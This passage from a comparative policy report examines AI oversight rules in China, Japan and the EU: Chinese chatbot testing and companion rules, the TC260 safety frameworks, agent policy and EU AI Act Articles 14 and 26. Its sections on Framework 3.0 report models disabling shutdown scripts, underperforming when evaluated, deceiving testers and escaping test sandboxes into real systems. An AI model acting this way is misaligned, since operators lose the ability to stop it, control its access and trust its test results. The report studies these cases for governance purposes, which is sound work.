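*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), by a researcher at Fudan University, compares a draft of the rules with laws in New York and California. In her account, the American laws let users decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese drafters assumed that users are vulnerable and wanted companies to build social values into the product. The contrast is helpful, but it makes the Chinese approach look more uniform than it is, since a ban on virtual partners for children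 can be justified without socialist theory.

### Whose control?

The five questions have fairly clear answers under the generative AI measures. The harms covered are mostly unlawful or offensive content, along with discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company controls the service day to day, but the regulator can overrule it. The company must test, file, moderate and report, both before release and during use. If it fails to do so, the authorities can apply penalties from other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and finally suspend the service under Article 21.

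This is close to the policy of the imaginary country B, whose regulator examined models for banned content. Individuals can complain to the company and to the authorities, and can have their personal data deleted. But these powers only let users object to a service, which falls short of human oversight. The Chinese rules make the provider responsible as an organisation and let it decide which of its staff, if any, can stop a particular output.

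China therefore differs greatly from Japan on the last of the five questions and less on the second. A Japanese company that ignores the ministries' advice on controllability faces no direct penalty, while a Chinese company that skips its filing can lose its product. Neither country's documents guarantee that someone with the authority to refuse will look at an individual case.

### Enforcement

The Cyberspace Administration reported that 346 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of March 2025. That June it reported that, in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 items of content. These figures are evidence of an active regulator, but they don't show how many models it turned away, or whether it did so over politics, fraud or missing paperwork.

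The human-like interaction rules set low fines. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health. These sums would be negligible for ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao has over 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. An order to stop the service would cost the company far more. Article 25 also requires app stores to check an app's assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove the app if it breaks the rules.

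Large companies changed their products before the July rules took effect. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported that Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were disabling agents that users could customise as tutors, assistants or companions. Tutors and work assistants are largely exempt, so the companies withdrew more than the rules required. This suggests they were cautious about where the legal line runs, though Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments". The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reported that the notice sent users to a separate companion app, so ByteDance did not stop offering companions. The rules made it awkward to offer companions in a general chatbot, and the companies reorganised in response, so the word "forces" in The Decoder's headline is a little too strong.

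### Do the tests reach catastrophic misuse?

The standard's list of 31 risks does not name biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Some dangerous answers would still count as failures. For example, bomb instructions might fall under the promotion of terrorism or harm to another person's health. But a refusal shows little about how much the model could help an attacker.

Outside the categories of socialist values and discrimination, the standard allows as few as 20 questions on each risk. That is 1% of a bank of 2,000, and a model passes if 90% of its answers are acceptable. It could therefore give a harmful answer to every question about physical and mental health and still pass. Regulators might well object, but they could not detect the problem from the score alone. A 10% tolerance is reasonable for rude or biased answers, which each do limited damage, but even one accurate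 answer about weapons may be too many.

The Indian newspaper Mint reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. The incident shows that a country with compulsory testing can have the same problem as countries without it, but one case can't establish how often this happens or whether the instructions would have worked.

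Open models weaken the filing requirement further. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, note with pride in the state-run *Global Times* that anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3. A person who runs the model on private machines is not using a filed service, and nobody monitors the answers. The same article describes a test, run by a data company and a Shanghai university outside the compulsory process, of 38 Chinese and foreign models on 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. So people in China are testing for dangerous knowledge, but a developer can complete the standard's tests without doing so. The government addresses the most extreme dangers in Framework 3.0, which is non-binding guidance.

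### Mandatory oversight or information control?

Madeline Carr, who studies the politics of cybersecurity at University College London, argues that China already has the mandatory oversight that Western AI firms now ask for. China's procedure supports her claim, since companies must assess public chatbots, open their records to inspectors and correct faults on demand. Mint draws a similar contrast with the United States, where many safeguards depend on companies' voluntary commitments. China could add compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities to its existing system without creating a new regulator.

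A competing interpretation is that the rules exist mainly to control information. The best evidence for this is that the list of risks starts with subversion of state power, and that whether a service must file depends on its influence on public opinion rather than the model's capability. A weak chatbot with a large audience therefore has to go through a filing process that doesn't apply to a much more capable system used only inside a company.

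The standard's quotas complicate this reading slightly. It requires at least 450 test questions on discrimination and 400 on violations of socialist values, a category that also includes violence, pornography and false information. But the library of banned keywords must contain at least 1,600 for socialist values and 900 for discrimination. Political control is clearly a central purpose, but a company that prepared only for political content would not meet the standard.

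The information-control reading explains more of the generative AI measures, including which services need to file and what the tests contain. It explains much less of the rules on couriers and AI companions. Carr's argument holds for the form of Chinese oversight, which is compulsory and comes before release. A Western firm that asks for mandatory tests of whether its models help to make weapons would recognise this procedure, but China's tests do not cover that risk.

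### AI Plus and a general law

Alongside these controls, the government wants AI used as widely as possible across the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an opinion on "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, services and daily life. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, describes the intended result as a cycle in which innovation and use drive each other, with safety built in at the core. According to Chen and Gu, more than 600 million people in China use generative AI, and over 30% of its larger manufacturers have adopted AI. These figures come from state media, and "adopted" can mean anything from using an office chatbot to redesigning an assembly line.

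AI companions are the clearest example of China promoting and controlling the same technology. 董 and 汪 point out that the AI Plus opinion calls for faster development of "companion" applications. Less than a year later, five agencies issued rules on the harm that such applications can do. The rules also encourage some uses, including care for children and company for the elderly, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Officials apparently want the industry to grow in these areas and to give up the techniques that keep users hooked.

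The AI Plus opinion also addresses safety. It includes the leadership's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but that call does not bind companies until regulators turn it into rules.

A general AI law could do that, but it has advanced slowly. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the national legislature planned only further research on AI legislation. In May the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", but none of the 14 bills it planned to submit that year was on AI, according to the list in the National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Smaller changes have gone ahead, including a revised Cybersecurity Law with provisions on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation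 on development of AI, low-altitude economy*.

On 4 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no unified national AI law and would accelerate work on one. Two days later, legislators ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

The State Council's May plan gives some idea of the intended scope. It mentions better legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chains, as well as rules for important uses of AI. Those rules could cover systems that the present measures exempt, such as a hospital's internal model, and could require a doctor to approve the model's output. The plan does not commit the drafters to either change.

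## How does China plan for AI escaping human control?

The Chinese government addresses loss of control mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document. China's compulsory tests for chatbots do not cover it. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. Framework 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft it, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement on the Xinhua news agency's website.

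In each version, TC260 lists AI risks, proposes technical countermeasures and recommends measures for regulators, companies and users. Each revision has given more space to loss of control. In 2024, TC260 covered it in a single entry about the future, and by 2026 it was describing things that models had reportedly done.

### From a future risk to a present one

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) includes an entry headed "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It describes an AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to "seize control from humans". Most of this matches Western accounts of loss of control. The exception is self-awareness, because a program could do everything else on the list without it.

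TC260 put the entry last among the "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the "traditional social order", and proposed little to address it. One of its two countermeasures for ethical risks was to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The other was to equip AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and similar sectors with emergency controls. Such controls might let an engineer stop a faulty system in a power station but would not help much once a model had copied itself to computers elsewhere.

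In another part of version 1.0, TC260 made a more ambitious proposal that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold" and require safety protection for them from design to maintenance. This would have regulated models by their capabilities, but the committee gave no figure for the threshold.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the drafters added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence to the scenario, before the AI gathers resources and seeks power. If abilities grow slowly, testers may notice warning signs in one model before the next arrives, but after a leap, their results for the old model may reveal little about the new one. TC260 also adopted "trusted application, preventing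 loss of control" as a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

The second version also had better countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix on trustworthy AI began by calling for human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. For "extreme situations", the drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version.

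The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive improvement means that an AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one. The framework raises the question of whether the speed and direction of this process could exceed what people can foresee and control. It calls for attention and vigilance but does not propose slowing the process down. On the day of its release, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed American executives' calls for moderation as a "coordinated play".

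| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might happen | AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | AI improves itself ever faster, and models resist shutdown or deceive testers |
| Place in the document | Last of the ethical risks | Governing principle and first item on trustworthy AI | Preface, governing principle and list of model faults |
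| Main form of human control | Emergency controls in key sectors | Final human decision, circuit breakers | Human approval and limited access for agents |

In its first principle, version 1.0 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds threats to "human survival and development". It also adds a proposal to study common rules for the "catastrophic risks" of AI, but still names promoting innovation as the first priority.

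### Models that refuse to stop

Framework 3.0 lists behaviour that departs from expectations under "model safety risks". To complete a task, a model may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The category also includes false outputs and attacks through malicious prompts. TC260 now treats disobedience as a technical fault that developers have to deal with, as well as a remote danger to society.

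The drafters support the entry with three kinds of incident:

- Some models that received an order to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
- Some noticed that they were under evaluation and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

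TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no company. The third closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, warned about models that leave test environments and attack "external real-world production systems", according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a fuller version of the Reuters report.

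A model can disable a shutdown script simply because the script would stop it from finishing a task, so such incidents do not establish that the model wants to survive. The result for the operator is the same either way. The drafters conclude that this behaviour threatens a system's controllability, its "interruptibility" and the validity of safety tests.

The last of these problems affects China's procedure for launching chatbots, because a model that recognises the test could pass and then behave differently afterwards. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on Framework 3.0 by the state broadcaster 央广网, cites an official from the regulator's data and technology centre who says that testing has gaps. He wants professionals to check regularly for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to evaluate the strength of models' safeguards.

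Framework 3.0 also describes cyberattacks that no human ordered. An agent with a legitimate goal may break a rule, form the intention to attack and carry it out by itself. Unlike in the usual case of misuse, where the system obeys a malicious person, everyone involved may have good intentions and still be unable to prevent the damage. Western writers on loss of control are concerned with the same problem.

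The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), also covers narrower problems than AI escaping human control. In its entry on robots, TC260 warns that one out-of-control machine in a warehouse or on a production line could set off a chain of failures. In version 2.0, the drafters refer to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That danger comes from people who obtain the knowledge, and the AI that supplies it may still be under human control. Counting how often the term appears would therefore overstate the attention that TC260 pays to runaway AI.

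### Risk grades

In the first appendix to Framework 3.0, TC260 sets out three factors for grading risks: where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. A company or regulator is to assess a system on these factors, assign a grade and choose matching precautions. There are five grades, according to OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), a South Korean commentary that describes the appendices. Individual industries are to add detailed rules.

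Suppose a museum uses a model to translate labels and a railway uses the same model to schedule trains. The railway's use is more dangerous and affects more people, so its system should receive a higher grade and stricter precautions. This grading scheme is sensible for ordinary accidents because it matches precautions to the likely harm.

The grading system is less suited to self-improving AI. A developer might use a very capable model only in its own laboratory, to help design the next one. Such a model has few users and no obvious public application, so it would score low on two of the three factors, even though recursive improvement is most likely to start in this setting. The intelligence factor could still raise the grade if assessors give it enough weight. Framework 3.0 also addresses laboratory work to some extent through its safety guidelines for research and development.

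A deputy director at a state cyberspace institute told the broadcaster that companies should assess themselves, outside bodies should verify the results and regulators should make spot checks. The deputy director also said that tests should continue after launch as the technology changes. In theory, this means a developer's own judgement is not final, but the independence of the outside checks will depend on who chooses and pays the assessors.

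TC260 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new technology under supervision with some room for error. OhmyNews reports that these have entry criteria for each field and conditions under which a participant is exempt from liability. (The same document uses "sandbox" for the isolated computer environments from which models have escaped. The two have little in common except the name.)

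### What to do with an agent

The Framework has a separate appendix on agents, which fills nine pages in Chinese, compared with two for the principles of the whole Framework. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, explains the emphasis in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the text of a state television interview. He argues that since late 2025, models have moved from answering questions to performing tasks, and that their online actions now have effects in the physical world.

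OhmyNews describes four main controls in the appendix:

- **Identity:** each agent receives its own identity, so that a company can trace an action to the agent that took it.
- **Least privilege:** the agent gets only the access that its task requires.
- **Human approval:** a person must approve high-risk operations.
- **Withdrawal:** when a company retires an agent, it revokes the agent's credentials and clears any processes that are still running.

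The commentary compares this to personnel management, from hiring and delegation to approval and departure. The comparison works well for withdrawal, which companies could easily forget. A law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026), gives an example in which an administrator's agent keeps a login credential in its memory, and an ordinary user later gets it to create an unauthorised account. This can happen without a brilliant or rebellious AI if nobody takes away the agent's access.

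Human approval of high-risk operations is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. It is more definite than the advice in Japan's Guidelines, which let companies choose between an approval step and an alert. But the Chinese approach does not put a human in the loop for every operation, and someone still has to decide which ones count as high-risk.

Human approval also depends on what the approver knows. The Mondaq commentary describes an AI finance assistant that is misled by a forged invoice and recommends an urgent payment. The manager trusts its explanation and authorises the transfer. The records then show a proper human decision, and the agent's role is harder to detect. A model that deceives evaluators, as in TC260's examples, could presumably mislead a busy manager too.

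Limits on access do not rely on the agent's honesty in the same way, if another system enforces them. But TC260 also reports that some models have gained access without permission, so a company has to protect the limits as carefully as it sets them. The four controls are better suited to agents that make mistakes or are manipulated by an attacker than to a model that can defeat its own safeguards.

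### Ideology and export controls

Western texts on AI safety rarely treat ideological security, meaning the protection of the official political ideology, as a risk category. Version 1.0 of TC260's Framework listed it among the interests that false or harmful AI content could threaten, alongside citizens' lives and property. OhmyNews reports that it remains a concern in version 3.0. Under the Framework, a model can therefore be dangerous because of a political answer it gives, even if its operator has complete control over it.

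The Korean commentary lists other concerns as absent from American documents, including "cognitive warfare", "information cocoons", threats to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. This list exaggerates how unusual China is, since an information cocoon is close to what English speakers call a filter bubble, and Japan's Guidelines also cover disinformation and energy consumption. Ideological security is a stronger example of a real difference.

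TC260 also includes an entry on supply chains, complaining that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. The entry dates back to version 1.0, and version 3.0 lists it among the "inherent" risks of AI, alongside false outputs and models that don't follow instructions. Trade restrictions are not inherent in an algorithm, but they are a real practical concern. If a hospital's AI depends on foreign software and the supplier withdraws, the hospital may be unable to repair the system or even run it.

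Control here means state control, as in the older meaning of "controllable" in Chinese leaders' speeches. A developer can find a second supplier, as TC260's supply chain advice implies, but it cannot change another country's export rules.

China has export controls of its own. In version 1.0, TC260 told companies to follow export rules when they provide models and algorithms abroad. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 entries, including AI models, to the national list of controlled technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Fourteen of the entries would be outright bans and 26 would require a licence. Exporters must register such transfers while the draft is under discussion. The Framework's objection is therefore to other countries' restrictions on China, not to export controls in general.

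The third appendix states the same concern as principles. According to OhmyNews, the criteria for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The second is a request to other governments, made when many countries buy technology from both China and the United States, and engineers could not build it into a model.

OhmyNews concludes that Americans fear humans losing control of technology, while China fears technology escaping the order of state and society. Much of the Framework fits that description of China, but the passage on shutdown scripts concerns an operator who cannot stop a machine, which is a problem under any political system. TC260 includes both concerns in the document without ranking them.

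### The agent policy and the coming standard

On 8 May 2026, four months before Framework 3.0, the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents. The three bodies present it as part of the AI Plus programme, according to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China. The policy was meant to spread the use of agents as well as make them safer.

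The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system weaknesses. Under the policy, developers should get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. For example, if an agent starts deleting the wrong files, the company has to notice, interrupt the task, prevent further deletions and restore the missing files.

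Chinese policy comes closest to human oversight in the agent policy, under which users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say over them. Version 2.0 of the Framework had given the final decision to "humans" without specifying whether this meant users, companies or officials.

The wording still permits quite different products. An agent could ask before each purchase, or it could buy first and let the user cancel within an hour. Both give the user some form of final say, but the second does not help if the seller does not accept cancellations. A patient or job applicant affected by an agent's decision may also not be its "user". If a company uses an agent to sort applications, the user is probably the company.

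Reuters writes that the policy "requires" these things of developers, which is probably too strong, since the Mondaq commentary classes it as a policy document. The lawyers still see a risk of liability under existing law. Their example is an AI customer service agent that should only look up orders but has enough access to issue refunds. If it pays out money by mistake, a court or regulator may find that the company failed to set reasonable limits or an approval procedure. Japanese directors face a similar incentive to follow guidance that carries no fines.

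China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. It would be binding, unlike the Framework and the existing standard on agent identity, which OhmyNews lists as GB/Z 185-2026 (GB/Z marks a guiding technical document). Human approval and withdrawal of access could become mandatory if the drafters include them. The standard's effect will depend on details such as which agents it covers and whether companies can certify themselves.

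### Guidance as a yardstick

In his television interview, Wen accepts that Framework 3.0 is not compulsory, but says regulators can use it as a yardstick for a company's conduct, so companies should meet it first. He adds that voluntary compliance can win customers' trust.

Wen's argument is more persuasive in China than it would be in Japan, because the Cyberspace Administration already inspects public AI services and can suspend them. A developer that depends on the regulator's goodwill has good reason to follow a document produced under that regulator's direction. The argument is weaker for models that never reach the public, since the generative AI measures exempt them. Wen is an academic describing what regulators could do, and he gives no example of a regulator citing the Framework when penalising a company.

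Sheehan and Singer reached a similar view of version 2.0 by comparing it with a voluntary framework on AI risk from the American standards institute NIST. They expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading.

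The work on a mandatory agent standard supports their prediction, but only tentatively. A 2024 proposal called for registering the most capable systems, yet the rules for public chatbots still set no capability threshold for registration. The government has moved quickly where it already had an interest in controlling content. Agents will be a better test of whether it will move as quickly on loss of control.

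Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for a domestic audience, which makes its passages on human survival less likely to be diplomacy. TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event and not at the United Nations the following week, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer had considered whether the main audience was foreign because version 2.0 came with an official English translation and called for international cooperation.

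Version 3.0 gives some support to both readings. The appendix on agents has practical use for Chinese companies, while the right not to take sides is plainly meant for foreign readers. A foreign ministry spokesman cited the new version the day after its release, when he urged stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The timing of the release, shortly before President Xi met President Trump, is poor evidence of a diplomatic purpose because TC260 publishes in the same week every year.

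This evidence does not establish how high loss of control ranks among the government's worries. Sheehan and Singer expected binding rules to remain focused mainly on political content, and judged that Beijing gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control over artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), but gave it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That judgement predates the incidents of summer 2026, and officials may have changed their minds since.

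### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* article

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", almost the same phrase he had used in 2023. He also told the authorities to pay close attention to AI's "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, two of the three categories in Framework 3.0. Two months later, Framework 3.0 included the phrase about human control (始终处于人类控制之下) in its fifth principle.

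The repetition makes it easier for officials to justify work on the subject, because they can quote Xi. But he did not specify who should exercise the control or how. The Framework's principle is a little more concrete, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The agent policy is the first of these texts to name the user.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published an article on an "intelligence explosion", a process in which machines improve themselves so quickly that human understanding falls behind. TC260 raised the same danger in its preface, in less dramatic terms. The article's appearance in a Party journal suggests that the subject is acceptable for discussion at a high level.

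However, a journal article does not change policy or require ministries or companies to do anything, and Party journals publish arguments that the government never adopts. A regulation or mandatory standard that limited self-improving systems would be firmer evidence, particularly if it applied inside developers' laboratories.

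## What does the European Union require?

Human oversight is a legal concept in the EU too, and is defined in more detail there than in any of the Japanese or Chinese documents. The AI Act deals with human control in two places. Articles 14 and 26 concern the person who oversees a high-risk AI system, such as one that helps decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment. A separate chapter concerns the developers of the most capable general-purpose models and the very large harms those models could cause. The rules for developers already apply, but the rules on the human overseer do not apply until December 2027.

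*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the idea of human oversight to the AI Principles that the OECD adopted in 2019. Japan, the United States and most EU countries belong to the OECD, so they shared the idea before the EU made it law.

### Article 14, clause by clause

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as the one on medical devices, and AI can be high-risk if the safety of a product covered by those laws depends on it. A chatbot that suggests recipes falls under neither annex.

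The first paragraph of the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts its name on it.

Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters particularly where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, so a provider can't use it to excuse a badly trained system.

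Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build these measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify them for the "deployer" to carry out. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

The fourth paragraph lists five abilities. Suppose a city's welfare office uses a system that scores benefit applications for likely fraud. The clerk who oversees it must be able to do the following:

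1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, such as a sudden jump in warnings about one district.
2. Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output.
3. Interpret the output correctly. For example, she should know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or just a high rank among that week's applications.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its result.
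5. Intervene in its operation or halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The stop must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". This is easy for a system that scores fraud risk, because clerks can go back to reading the files. Suddenly stopping a system that controls the pumps at a waterworks could do more damage than the original fault, so the provider has to work out beforehand how to stop it safely.

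The clerk needs all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers and regulators can disagree about how much she has to understand. The paragraph also doesn't require her to approve each result. In Baum and Laux's terms, the law gives her a switch, and she becomes a gate only if the provider or the office decides that results need her approval. The EU's general rule is therefore not a human-in-the-loop mandate, although people often describe it that way.

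The warning about over-reliance resembles the Japanese ministries' advice on automation bias. The EU's warning is in a binding article, but the article only requires the provider to enable the clerk to remain aware of the tendency, and a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that lawmakers chose human oversight to reduce risks "when there is no evidence that it actually works".

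The doubt is reasonable, but the claim goes too far. The experiment in which people anchored on an algorithm's score is evidence against simply having a person work alongside a machine. It is weaker evidence about the kind of overseer the Act requires, who is trained, understands the score and has the power to reject it.

### Two people for a face match

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces on camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras identified a visitor as a banned fan, two qualified employees would each have to confirm the match before a steward could turn him away.

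The two-person rule has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the strictest check in Article 14 may be missing where a mistake would do the most harm.

Police face other limits when they run recorded footage through such a system to find a suspect. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must ask a judge or an administrative authority for permission within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification from objective facts linked to the offence. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system and delete the personal data linked to that use. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the system's output alone.

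### What passes to the organisation that uses the system

A provider can supply a stop button but can't ensure that a competent person is there to use it. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This addresses Gaube and colleagues' complaint about organisations that hold people responsible without giving them the means. It is also more specific than Japan's controllability clause.

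The deployer has several other duties:

- It must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor how the system performs.
- If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use.
- It must report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
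- An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.
- For the uses in Annex III, it must inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

The deployer can organise its own staff as it chooses. The Act sets no maximum number of cases per overseer, so the welfare office could have one clerk oversee 400 scores a day. A regulator might object that a clerk with a minute per file lacks the "necessary support", but it would have to base its argument on that phrase alone.

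The applicant learns that the office used AI, but Articles 14 and 26 do not entitle him to have the clerk look at his file again. Any such right comes from other EU law, mainly on data protection. Article 14 protects him indirectly by giving powers to the person who oversees the system.

### Written but not yet applicable

The welfare clerk can't rely on any of this yet. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force six days earlier. It did not change the wording of either article. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and many national authorities were not in place, so keeping the original date would have imposed unjustified costs on companies.

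| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain AI practices, and the duty to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images made without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
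| Articles 14 and 26 for the products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. In 2029, a bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system with no stop button if the first copy went on sale in 2027 and the design has stayed the same. Developers update software often, so many systems will probably lose this exemption eventually, depending on what regulators count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the welfare office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

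The European Union has removed factory robots and other machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Those requirements must reflect Article 14 but need not reflect Article 26. A robot's manufacturer will therefore have to make oversight possible, but the factory's duty to appoint a competent overseer may have to come from another source, such as workplace safety law.

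The legislators also weakened a duty that already applies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support" AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need competence and training, but until December 2027 the weaker duty is the main one the Act imposes on staff training.

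Under the five-question test, the EU specifies precisely who must do what, and at what stage. On consequences, it is close to Japan for now, because a company that sells a high-risk system without a stop button today does not breach Article 14. Users of a Chinese companion app, by contrast, already have an enforceable right to end the conversation, although this does not help an operator control the system.

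Still, unlike guidance, a postponed law gives companies a legal deadline to prepare for. A hospital that signs a five-year contract now has good reason to ask for a system that will comply in 2028, and Spanish companies can already use AESIA's guide. How much companies prepare depends on whether they believe the new dates. The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "further delays" and told the Commission to have its support measures ready in time, but moving the deadline once has made it easier for companies to put off preparing.

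### The threshold for the largest models

The rules for general-purpose models are based on the model itself, regardless of how people use it. All providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. This is a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, can spread widely and can seriously affect the EU market because of the model's reach or its potential harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The term includes catastrophic risk but is broader.

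Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion single arithmetic steps. In an early question-and-answer document, the European Commission put the cost of training at that scale in the tens of millions and said that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

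Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough sign of danger. An efficiently trained model might be very capable while staying below the threshold, and an inefficient one might exceed it and be harmless. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold as technology develops. A provider above it can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The EU already applies the kind of threshold that TC260 proposed for China in 2024.

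According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of an openly released model with systemic risk must still notify the Commission and assess the dangers. A recall will not reach copies that people have already downloaded, so the assessment before release matters even more.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* contains the further duties. A provider must:

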